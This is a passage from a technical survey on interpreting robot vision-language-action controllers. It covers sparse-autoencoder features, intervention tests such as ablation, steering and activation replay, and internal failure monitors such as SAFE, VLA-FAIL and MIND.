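These percentages are consistent with the soup can ending up on the floor, but they come from a weak classifier. Swann and colleagues trained it on 30 hand-labelled features per dataset, 15 of each kind, and left out the ambiguous ones. They also looked at the measurements the classifier uses while labelling, so its 97–100% accuracy on those examples is partly circular.

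The formula has a bias as well. For LIBERO it is

score = −4.20 + 1.89 · onsets + 1.80 · coverage + 0.52 · peak − 0.36 · run length

and a score above zero means that the feature is probably general. Take a feature that switches on once in every single episode, with a peak of 1 and a run length of 0.1. Its score is −0.03, so the classifier narrowly calls it memorised, although nothing could be less specific to one scene. A signal for "the task is finished" would look much like this, and feature 445 gets a probability of only 0.58. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features tied to the start or end of an episode fit their scheme badly, and that rare but general features end up in the wrong group.

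They advise readers to compare models instead of taking the percentages literally. Such comparisons are limited because LIBERO and DROID have separate classifiers with different coefficients. The safest conclusion is that most features in these models are narrow and that more varied training data probably produces fewer narrow ones. The count does not show how much the robot relies on its memorised features, because it comes from training data rather than rollouts.

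Researchers can use the same measurements to track a model through fine-tuning. In π0.5 trained on DROID, the median probability of being general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 with knowledge insulation, a training method that protects the backbone from changes that fine-tuning would otherwise make. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and Swann and colleagues call the evidence weak. The idea is still attractive because a developer could check a model for memorisation without running a robot.

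### Features for events and for curved quantities

A person can name a feature in a language model by reading the passages that activate it. A robot's activations come with video and joint angles, and a burst of activity in the middle of a reach may not correspond to anything obvious. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore starts from the behaviour. Its program picks out key moments in the gripper's movement, groups them within each task by image, robot state and timing, and then looks for features that go with each group. A developer can start with "the moment before release" and look for its features, which is closer to how people investigate a failure. However, this method can easily miss a feature unrelated to any chosen event.

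Some quantities can't be represented by a single direction. The gripper's heading in the plane is a position on a circle, so it takes two numbers, a sine and a cosine. An ordinary autoencoder may split the circle into a dozen separate features, such as "moving left" and "moving left and slightly forward", and a developer reading the list has to guess that they belong together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) allows a feature to have several dimensions. A display could then show the heading as a point moving around a circle, which would be easy to read.

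### A good reconstruction can stop the robot

An autoencoder discards some information, and the reconstruction error may not show whether the robot needed it. The direct test is to replace h with its reconstruction ĥ while the controller runs and see whether the robot can still do the task.

π0.5 generates 50 action tokens at a time, and it is tempting to average them and train the autoencoder on one activation per chunk. When Grant and colleagues did this, the robot's success across the four LIBERO suites fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the autoencoder accounted for more than 95% of the variation in its input.

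An autoencoder can reproduce an average activation exactly even though the average omits the differences between tokens. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 in the token for approaching the cup, 2 in the token for grasping it and 6 in the token for lifting it. The average is 3. An autoencoder that returns 3 has no error, but once the program writes 3 into all three tokens, the controller can no longer distinguish approaching from lifting.

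In a separate comparison of five models, the effect depended on the architecture. The table gives the success rate with the reconstruction in place.

| Model | One activation per token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. X-VLA did better with averages, mostly because replacing each token separately had damaged it so much. These results don't give developers a rule for predicting the result for a sixth model.

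Part of the damage comes from how the program writes the result back. If it instead leaves h in place and adds only a correction, whatever the autoencoder missed stays in the network. With this method, the collapse disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT. Grant and colleagues also list GR00T and X-VLA as models where it disappeared, although neither had collapsed in the table above, and they don't mention π0.5.

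The original OpenVLA failed for another reason. It chooses each action token from 256 bins, so a slight error in the activation can change the bin, and the errors add up over the seven tokens of an action. Its autoencoders accounted for 87–96% of the variation in the activations, but the robot never succeeded with the reconstruction in place, except when only the last layer was replaced. Anyone who publishes a picture of a controller's features should report the success rate with the reconstruction in place as well as the reconstruction error.

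### Browsing features next to the video

Grant and colleagues published their results online as Action Atlas, a browser for more than 520 autoencoders from five VLAs, with 79 named concepts and over 10,000 videos. A visitor can choose a concept, such as an object or a kind of motion, and view rollouts and the features associated with that concept.

The program scores how strongly each feature is linked to a concept. It takes the difference between the feature's average strength in episodes with and without the concept, divides it by the spread, and multiplies the result by the share of samples in which the feature is active. A feature that averages 3 with the concept and 1 without it, has a spread of 1, and is active in 40% of samples scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A more distinctive feature, with a difference of 3 and the same spread, scores 0.3 if it is active in only 10% of samples. Multiplying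 by the share of active samples favours features that are active often enough to matter, but it lowers the score of a feature for a rare event, such as dropping the cup.

The names cover very little of the network. With four features per number, π0.5's action expert alone has 18 × 4,096, or almost 74,000 features, but the Atlas lists 46 concepts for the whole model. A search by concept finds only what somebody thought to look for, so it misses the features that respond to a shadow on the table or to a particular camera angle. These have no entry, and they may be the ones causing a failure. Names can stay accurate on new episodes, as the section on failure reports describes, but a developer should check each one.

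Comparing models is harder still, because each autoencoder numbers its features in its own way. Feature 128 in one doesn't correspond to feature 128 in another. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares VLAs with world-action models, which also generate an imagined future, without matching individual features between them. It applies the four measurements of Swann and colleagues, with some additions, to both kinds of model and classifies the features by how they behave over an episode.

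### What a list of features leaves out

A list of features shows the controller's dynamics best. In the heatmap under the video, a reader can see which features change and when, for a few dozen features at a time. The heatmap covers only the layers that have an autoencoder, and only the part of each activation that the autoencoder can reconstruct.

A developer can see plasticity by running two saved versions of a controller through the same autoencoder. This works only while the newer version is close to the one the autoencoder learned from. If each version has its own autoencoder, the developer can compare statistics, as Swann and colleagues did, but can't follow one feature through training.

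Long-term memory unexpectedly appears as the thousands of features tied to single training scenes. These features show that the weights hold something about a scene, but not which weights hold it. For short-term memory, the developer has to train an autoencoder on the recurrent activity or the stored memory vectors. π0.5 has neither, so there is nothing to train the autoencoder on.

The list and heatmap leave out almost all of the network's structure. The list gives each feature's layer, but not which features strengthen or weaken which others, which someone would need to know to work out why the gripper opened too early. The heatmap can also mislead. Feature 1902, for carrying, regularly switches on after feature 1129, for grasping, so a viewer may think the first burst of activity causes the second. This can't happen within the network, because π0.5 keeps no activity from one run to the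 next. Instead, the grasp moves the object, the camera records it, and the new image activates the carrying feature.

### Drawing the links

Links within a single run do exist, and attribution graphs show them. The nodes are the neurons or features that are active for one particular input. The strength of the arrow from node s to node t is

arrow(s → t) = a_s · ∂t/∂a_s

that is, the activity of s multiplied by how fast t changes with it. The program keeps the strongest arrows and drops the rest.

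Controllers A and B from the section on saliency maps are a good test because no input map could distinguish them. Their graphs differ exactly where the networks do. For the input (1, 3), the graph for controller A has an arrow of 2 from x1 to h1 and an arrow of 3 from x2 to h2. The graph for controller B has an arrow of 1 from x1 to h1, an arrow of 3 from x2 to h1, and an arrow of 1 from x1 to h2.

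In real networks, an arrow can be misleading about what would happen if a node were switched off, because a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Many versions of the method also hold the attention weights fixed, so the graph shows what a token took from the basket's patch but not why it attended to that patch. Each graph explains one output for one input, so a developer has to compare many graphs to learn how a controller handles baskets in general.

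Researchers have used the method on models larger than today's VLAs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, and built a program that traces the neurons without training an autoencoder. In their 35-billion-parameter model, about ten times the size of π0.5, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output.

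Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, trained so that, for any one input, most can be removed without changing the output. The input weights of controller A split into two pieces, one from x1 to h1 and one from x2 to h2. When x2 is zero, only the first is needed. Because the pieces are parts of the stored weights, they are the closest thing to a readable drawing of a large network's structure, and comparing them before and after fine-tuning could show what the training changed. Linsefors cites Goodfire's VPD, a decomposition of a language model in which the feed-forward blocks have fewer working pieces than neurons, and counts this as evidence against superposition in those blocks.

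No one seems to have published an attribution graph or parameter decomposition of a robot controller. Grant and colleagues compare seven studies of VLA internals, including their own, and all seven analysed neurons, features, directions or whole activations.

A VLA's output is awkward to trace, which is probably the main reason, since size can't be. A language model produces one token at a time, and that token's probability is a natural end point for a graph. π0.5 produces a chunk of 50 actions over ten rounds of correction. With 64 active features per action token in each of the action expert's 18 layers, the full graph for one chunk would have 576,000 nodes before pruning, not counting the backbone. A developer would have to narrow the question first, for example to the gripper command in the tenth action during the last round.

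Fewer people may also be working on the general problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had long aimed to break whole networks into parts and describe how the parts interact, but that over the past year it had moved substantially towards research with more immediate uses in AI safety.

A developer who suspects that one feature affects another can test that link without a complete graph. They switch off the first feature and record whether the second changes in the same run.

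## Checking the picture by changing the network

Switching off a feature tests its links to other features. The developer can also test the feature's label by watching what the robot does while the feature is off. A feature can be strong in every video frame where the gripper closes and still have no effect on the gripper.

### Activity that matches the behaviour without causing it

Take a controller with an input x, which is 1 when an object is between the fingers and 0 otherwise, and two neurons:

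g1 = x, g2 = x, grip command u = 0·g1 + 1·g2

On a heatmap, the rows for g1 and g2 are identical, and the label fits both. But the gripper closes as before when a developer sets g1 to zero and stays open when they set g2 to zero, so only the label on g2 describes something the controller uses.

Cameras make this worse because the robot sees its own gripper. A feature that responds to the sight of closed fingers correlates almost perfectly with the grip command, after a short delay.

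The same doubt applies to linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted such probes to four VLAs. The probes recovered the position of the robot's hand very well (R² of 0.81 to 1.00) and the robot's movement commands less well. Most of these models receive the robot's state as an input, so a probe can be expected to recover it even if later layers don't use it.

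### The procedure

1. Predict. Write down what should change, in which direction, and how to measure it, for example "the hand's highest point will be lower".
2. Change the part. Set it to zero or to a fixed value, add a direction to the activation, or replace the activation with one from another run.
3. Run full rollouts with the change in place, using the same starting positions and starting noise as for the unmodified controller.
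4. Compare the result with no change and with a random change of equal size.

The third step takes the most time, but comparing single commands isn't enough for a robot. As Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, a changed action changes the scene, and with it the next activation. Suppose a change raises the hand an extra 2 mm in every chunk of actions. After 20 chunks the hand is 4 cm too high if nothing corrects it, but hardly off at all if the controller uses each new image to correct the error. They also point out that the same change in action can have different effects in different states, so testing from one starting position isn't enough.

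The random change shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. If the developer adds the direction (3, 4), which has length 5, a fair control adds another vector of that length, such as (4, −3). Matching the size is harder when the developer replaces a whole activation. If the old and new activations both have length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the replacement moves the activation by about 4.5. Replacing it with a random vector of length 10 typically moves it by about 14, which disturbs the network far more. An activation recorded during a third, unrelated task is then a fairer control.

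### Turning up the "slow" neurons

Häon and colleagues tested the neuron labels they had read from the vocabulary. They picked neurons in OpenVLA whose labels concerned speed, sorted them into a "fast" group and a "slow" group of 10 or 20 neurons each, and fixed every neuron in one group at the same activity, from 2 to 20. They ran each setting ten times on each of ten long LIBERO tasks. The robot's hand moved on average 27.73% farther, and up to 148.54% farther, with the fast group fixed than with the slow group fixed.

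This figure compares the fast group with the slow group, not with the unmodified model. If the hand moved 10 mm per step with the unmodified model and the slow group cut that to 7.8 mm, the difference would be about 28% even if the fast group had no effect.

The trials on a real UR5 arm suggest that something like this happened. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, to carry a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height and to move a toy seal to a plate at three speeds. The instructions in the training data never mentioned height or speed, so the model had to connect the words associated with the neurons to the movements by itself. For each concept, the researchers set six neurons to 10 and compared this with no change, with adding a word such as "low" to the instruction, and with setting six random neurons to 10.

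| Group turned up | Result over ten rollouts |
|---|---|
| "Low" | Lowest paths of all |
| "High" | About the same as no change |
| "Slow" | Smallest movements of all |
| "Fast" | About the same as no change |
| Six random neurons | About the same as no change |

Adding a word to the instruction had a weaker effect than changing the matching neurons. Two of the four labels passed the test. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast, which is possible but would need a separate test.

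The height result is stronger than the speed result. In the speed trials, the program computed commands for every variant, but the arm carried out only the unmodified ones. The trials therefore show that the slow neurons shrink the next command, but they don't show whether the robot would finish the task more slowly. The label "slow" is also imprecise, because three of the six neurons mainly favour the word "safe". The control is weak too, because it uses only one random group per task, and setting different neurons to 10 doesn't guarantee that the activation changes by the same amount.

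### The smallest change that moves a reading

Buurmeijer and colleagues turned their probes into a controller. If a probe estimates a quantity as ξ = W·x + b and the estimate is above the allowed maximum, the program adds the smallest vector that brings it back to the limit:

u = (ξ_max − ξ) · W / |W|²

With W = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the estimate is 7. To lower it to 5, the program adds −2 · (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.24, −0.32) to x, and the new activation (0.76, 0.68) gives an estimate of 5. The program adds the same vector to every token. If the estimate is already within bounds, it adds nothing.

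The formula guarantees that the estimate reaches the value the developer wants, so only a rollout can show whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. The table gives the share of π0.5's rollouts that showed the preferred behaviour, out of 100 for the bottle and 50 for each task on the real arm.

| Preferred behaviour | No change | Changed instruction | Method of Häon and colleagues | Linear controller |
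|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the bottle at its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp the coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick the banana for the blender, not the fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick the glass bowl for the oven, not the plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These effects are large and in the predicted direction, but Buurmeijer and colleagues didn't include a random change in the rollouts. This matters most for the two choices between objects, which may be easy to shift because the unmodified model was close to 50:50. A quite different change, the one from Häon and colleagues, also pushed the model to 94% for the glass bowl.

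The comparison between the two methods is also uneven, because the linear controller learned from labelled rollouts of the same task, whereas the neuron method uses no training data. Only seven of the fifty rollouts (14%) contained the handle grasps that the probe had to recognise. Its direction might represent something else those seven had in common, such as the mug's position. The test shows that the direction affects the grasp, whatever it represents.

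In another trial the robot had to keep its lift below 10 cm or above 20 cm while carrying an object. The linear controller did much better than the unmodified model on both limits. Häon and colleagues' method met the 10 cm limit about 74% of the time and never met the 20 cm limit, which is similar to their finding that "low" works and "high" doesn't. Clipping the motion commands also worked well. It reveals nothing about the network, but a developer who only wants a lower lift can use it.

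### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues changed far more at once. They recorded a controller's activations during task A, then ran it on task B and overwrote its activations with the recording at every step. They reasoned that if the activations represent a goal such as "pick up the cup", the robot should look for the cup in the new scene, and if they represent a path, the hand should go where the cup was during task A.

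Each step's score is the difference between how closely the robot's action matched the direction of the action in task A and how closely it matched that in task B. Differences within ±0.05 counted as ties. The headline rate is the share of the remaining steps that were closer to task A. If 60 of 100 steps were ties, 39 were closer to A and one was closer to B, the headline rate would be 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, even though most steps were ties. A report of the headline rate should therefore also give a rate that includes ties.

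| Model | Closer to task A, ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7%, measured from the hand's velocity |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1%, scored per rollout without ties |

SmolVLA's rate averages two different experiments, so it doesn't by itself show that the model resists the replay. Replaying the action expert gave 78.6% and replaying the part that reads images and text gave 25.6%, while π0.5's figure comes from the action expert alone. In SmolVLA the program also replaced only what the feed-forward blocks add to each token and left the rest of the activation in place. Because of these differences, the table doesn't show which model follows a path more rigidly.

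π0.5's 99.6% has a more basic problem. The replay overwrote the outputs of layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, for all 50 action tokens. Only the final output step comes after them. Grant and colleagues confirm that when they also reuse the recorded run's starting noise, the action matches the recorded one exactly. The replay is thus close to playing back recorded commands, and a controller that located every object perfectly would score just as high.

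The controls fit this reading. Random vectors of the same length at the same layers gave about 50%, which is chance. Playing the recorded activations in shuffled order gave 87%, compared with 100% in the right order. A robot that carries out its commands in the wrong order isn't following a path, so the score mostly reflects the general direction of its movements. When Grant and colleagues compared whole paths instead, 87% of 338 rollouts were closer to task A's path.

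### The same replay on a real arm

For the physical test, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e arm, and it succeeded in 76.2% of trials. They then replayed one task while giving the model the instruction for another.

| What the program wrote into the last two layers | Trials that followed block stacking when told to move the plush toy | Trials that followed the plush-toy task when told to stack blocks |
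|---|---|---|
| Recording of the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight trials counted as failures, the arm did reach for the toy, but couldn't grip the soft material and went on to something else.

Next they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. This shows that by the last two layers the network has turned the goal into a movement to a particular place, with no remaining reference to "the block" that could adapt to the scene.

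The replay trials don't show that the controller's weights hold fixed positions, because the same controller reached the moved object without the replay. The trials also can't explain the soup on the floor, although Grant and colleagues present the replay as the mechanism behind such failures. Replaying only an early layer would be more informative, because the later layers would still attend to the new scene and could correct the movement.

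We learn more about the soup from their plain behavioural tests. Changing the name of the object in the instruction while keeping the scene fixed made no significant difference to where π0.5's hand ended up. On one long task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one range but succeeded from 23 and 20 out of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. Both results suggest that the controller relies on familiar layouts.

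### Taking the instruction away

Grant and colleagues also gave the models an empty instruction. In LIBERO's Object suite, the object to move can usually be inferred from the scene, but in the Goal suite, the same scene allows ten different tasks.

| Model | Object: with instruction | Object: empty | Goal: with instruction | Goal: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
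| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |

The models mostly need the instruction when the scene doesn't make clear which task to do, though SmolVLA needs it even when the scene does. Even when the models need the instruction, they may not follow its meaning. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 rollouts.

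Yet a linear probe on the network's late layers could identify the type of prompt (correct, empty, negated and so on) with more than 99% accuracy. The detailed results give a figure only for π0.5, 99.3%. An empty prompt and one that begins with "don't" differ in their wording, so the probe can succeed without the network having understood either. A display that labelled the direction the probe found "instruction understood" would therefore be wrong.

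Grant and colleagues also ran the best-controlled experiment described here. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited one layer of the part of the network that reads the text so that its activations resembled those under the real instruction. The table shows how many rollouts completed the chosen task.

| | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
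|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler and the right edit | 113 of 150 | 26 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler and a random edit of equal size | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler and another task's edit | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

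For π0.5, the edit added a single direction to every instruction token at layer 2. The other models needed a separate direction for each position. Unlike with the replay in the last two layers, nearly the whole network can still respond to the scene after this edit, and the robot still had to find the object and move to it. This is therefore a real test of the label "goal", which passed in four models and failed in OpenVLA-OFT. However, the edit only restores a task the model already does well, and Grant and colleagues didn't try it against a competing instruction.

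### Which words change the action

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, made finer changes to the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They swapped words for synonyms or broader terms, reversed directions such as "left", named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the text. For each altered instruction, they replaced one layer's activation with the one from the run on the original instruction, and measured how the error of the predicted action changed.

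Reversed directions and empty text had strong effects. Naming an absent object had little more effect than using a synonym, which agrees with the rollouts by Grant and colleagues, where π0.5 was insensitive to object names. But directions clearly affect the action, so the label "the model ignores language" would be too simple.

The study used 10,000 recorded moments and no rollouts, so a change in the predicted action may be too small to affect the task. It also measured every error against the original demonstration, so a controller that correctly went right when "left" was changed to "right" would get a worse score.

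To save time, Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effect of each layer with a gradient, then checked selected layers by replacing the activations. The two sets of results were closely correlated for GR00T (0.946) but almost uncorrelated for π0.5 (0.089), and for reversed directions the gradient estimate had the wrong sign in several layers. The arrows in an attribution graph use the same kind of approximation, so anyone who draws such a graph for π0.5 should check the important arrows by replacing activations.

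### When removing a feature does nothing

The simplest intervention is to set one feature of a sparse autoencoder to zero. Grant and colleagues did this for 15,096 combinations of a concept and a task. The success rate didn't change at all in 28% of cases for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT.

Removing one feature may not change the robot's behavior, probably mainly because several features carry the same information. Suppose a gripper closes whenever the sum of features p and q is above 0.5, and both are at 1 during a grasp. Removing either one leaves the sum at 1, so the gripper still closes. Only removing both keeps it open, so a developer who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the gripper.

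Removing a feature that wasn't active also leaves the activation unchanged. In GR00T, removing features early in a rollout lowered the average success rate from 100% to 70%, almost as much as removing them throughout, while removing them in the middle or at the end lowered it to 86%. Success rate is a coarse measure, because an arm can hesitate or take a detour and still put the bowl on the plate.

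Before calling a feature irrelevant, a developer should confirm that it was active, remove it together with features that behave like it, and measure the path as well as the outcome.

A large effect needs equally careful interpretation. In most layers of the action networks of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of the removals cut the success rate by 50 points or more. Removing a feature that supports all movement would have this effect, whatever the feature's label. If the label "bowl" is right, removing that feature should hurt tasks with a bowl and not others. In one π0.5 test, removing features chosen for their link to a concept left the success rate at 93%, whereas removing features chosen for their link to the motor commands lowered it by 14 points.

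### States the network never normally enters

Every test in this section puts numbers into the network that it didn't compute. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the robot study, despite the shared surname) shows that this can easily produce an unnatural state. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle, even though both original points were normal.

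Such a state is harmless if the rest of the network ignores the difference. It is misleading if it wakes up a pathway that is normally silent. Take a motor command

u = h1 + ReLU(h2 − 5)

where h2 responds to the brightness of the room and never exceeds 4. In normal use h2 has no effect. A developer who sets it to 9 adds 4 to the command, sees the arm move, and concludes that h2 drives the arm.

A random change of equal size may not catch this mistake, because it may miss the silent pathway. Measuring how far the activation is from normal doesn't reliably catch it either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) hid silent pathways in four language models so that they knew which interventions had worked through them. On one of their two tasks, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the false successes, whose activations tended to be closer to normal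 than those of the genuine successes.

Their own test repeats the intervention while holding every later neuron within its range in normal runs with the same output, and records how much of the effect disappears. In the example, ReLU(h2 − 5) is always zero in normal runs, so the test holds it at zero, which removes the whole movement and exposes the mistake. The test separated false from genuine successes well when single neurons left their normal range (scoring 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance). It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal.

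Liu and Chen found such false successes at a rate of at most 0.8% in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they deliberately searched for an intervention outside the usual directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on one task were suspect. An ordinary test of a named feature is probably less prone to false successes, but nobody has measured the rate for a VLA.

The objection matters less for the replay in π0.5. The replayed activations were far from normal for the new scenes, but they went into the last two layers, so almost no network remained in which they could activate a normally dormant pathway. The objection is more serious for the neurons that Häon and colleagues fixed at values of up to 20, and for the goal edits at layer 2, because many layers follow.

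A developer can reduce the risk by finding the highest activity a neuron reaches in ordinary recordings and staying below it. Testing several strengths also helps. When Grant and colleagues blended the recording with π0.5's own activations, the robot followed the recorded task in none of 35 rollouts at zero strength, 4 at a quarter, 34 at a half and all 35 at full strength. At quarter strength it also completed its own task only 19 times, compared with 34 without the recording. A weak intervention partly just makes the robot worse at its task, so the success rate belongs next to every effect a developer reports.

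## Reporting a failure from inside the controller

Changing features one at a time happens after a rollout, but the same features can also feed a monitor that raises an alarm while the robot is moving. An alarm needs only one number that rises when an attempt is going wrong. To explain the failure as well, the monitor has to break that number down into parts that a person can name accurately.

### Alarms from a single score

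*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that turns the activations of a VLA's last layer into a failure score. The network trains on successful and failed rollouts from several tasks, with one label per rollout. In one version, it gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total. The program uses conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold for each moment from the scores of successful rollouts, so that a new successful rollout stays below it with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds only if the new rollouts are similar to those used to set the threshold.

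The usual measure for such a score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On simulated tasks left out of training, the summing version of SAFE averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

AUROC doesn't measure when the alarm goes off. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares alarms with annotated failure times and reports that the summing version was late on average in three of four settings. For OpenVLA on new tasks, the delay was 27% of the rollout's length. An alarm that late can stop the arm, but it can't prevent the failure.

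*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that needs no failed rollouts and raises an alarm when either of two scores is too high. The first score measures how far the last layer's activations are from those in the fine-tuning data. It scales each deviation by the normal spread in that direction, so a deviation of 0.5 counts for more where activations usually vary by 0.1 than where they vary by 1. The second score compares consecutive plans. If a controller predicts 50 actions and executes 25, the remaining 25 overlap with the next plan, and a large disagreement between them suggests that the plan keeps changing.

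The two scores together add 1 to 3 milliseconds to each run of the model. Knowing which one caused the alarm gives a rough explanation, since it separates an unfamiliar situation from an unstable plan. But Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. It may also miss the soup can failure, because an arm that repeats a practised movement produces consistent plans.

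Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, add a predicted failure type, such as a failed grasp, to the alarm. They train their detector only on the part of a failed rollout before the mistake, so that it learns the warning signs and not what a failed scene looks like. The predicted type describes what is about to go wrong but not why. On unfamiliar real-robot tasks, the detector's first guess was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common type.

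### Naming features by a fixed rule

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) builds its alarm from features that already have names. The method, MIND, records the activations of a middle layer while the controller runs, then trains a sparse autoencoder on them. For OpenVLA, the autoencoder has 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active for each token.

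The autoencoder processes each token separately. Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann and colleagues found mostly memorised features partly because they averaged the tokens in each frame. This is plausible, but none of MIND's ablations isolates the effect of averaging.

To name the features, they first draw up a list of concepts. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels each frame with the concepts that are true at that moment. The program then calculates two numbers for every pair of feature and concept:

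precision = frames where the feature fires and the concept is true / frames where the feature fires

recall = frames where the feature fires and the concept is true / frames where the concept is true

If a feature fires in 200 frames, and the gripper is about to close in 184 of them, the precision is 0.92. If the gripper is about to close in 1,000 frames altogether, the recall is 0.184. A concept can become a feature's name if the precision is at least 0.9, the recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall.

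The name must then meet the same limits when tested on episodes that were not used to choose it. The firings must come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one episode. On OpenVLA, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names when the robot started from new positions. Features also kept their names on a task that was new to MIND.

No single neuron in OpenVLA passed the same test. This is some evidence against reading a robot controller neuron by neuron, although a neuron may have one clear function that isn't on the list. But in π0.5's action expert, neurons did nearly as well as features, with 6 to 8 named concepts per task compared with 7 to 10.

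Because the limit on recall is low, a feature's inactivity is poor evidence that its concept is absent. A feature with a recall of 0.05 is inactive in 95% of the frames where its concept is true.

### From features to a note

For each named feature, the monitor keeps five numbers: whether the feature is active now, the fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and how often it has recently switched on or off. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the history and kept only the first number, the AUROC on OpenVLA's Goal suite fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

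A logistic model combines all these numbers, z_j, into a failure score:

s = w_0 + Σ_j w_j · z_j

The program learns the weights from successful rollouts and from the part of each failed rollout after the failure began. It takes the start of the failure to be the last time the robot dropped the object, or the step by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached a stage that the failed one never reached, whichever is earlier. It raises an alarm only if the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row, and it sets that threshold so that about 5% of the successful training rollouts cause a false alarm.

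Because the score is a sum, it splits exactly into contributions:

s − s̄ = Σ_j w_j · (z_j − z̄_j)

The bars mark averages over successful frames. A concept's contribution to the alarm is the sum of the terms of all features that share its name.

Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a robot that should pick up a black bowl but closes its gripper short of it. The video doesn't show whether the controller misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. But "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off. If the controller had misjudged the position, "gripper near bowl" should have come on too, in the wrong place. MIND therefore reports an early decision to close.

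The table shows an example of such a case, with invented weights and only one number per concept, the share of recent frames in which that concept's feature was active.

| Concept | Weight | Average in successes | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl grasped | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gripper closing next | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Gripper near bowl | −1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Arm approaching bowl | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

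The contributions add up to 3.6. If an average successful frame scores −2, this one scores 1.6.

The split is exact, but it explains the monitor's score, not the controller's action. If two features always switch on together, training can give the weight to either one without changing the score, and that changes the ranking of concepts. The ranking was still fairly stable. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted the monitor on 20 resampled datasets, the top concept of an alarm stayed among the first three in a median of 90 to 95% of the refits. The split also applies only to the linear score. For π0.5 in simulation, they report results from a monitor based on decision trees, whose score doesn't split this way.

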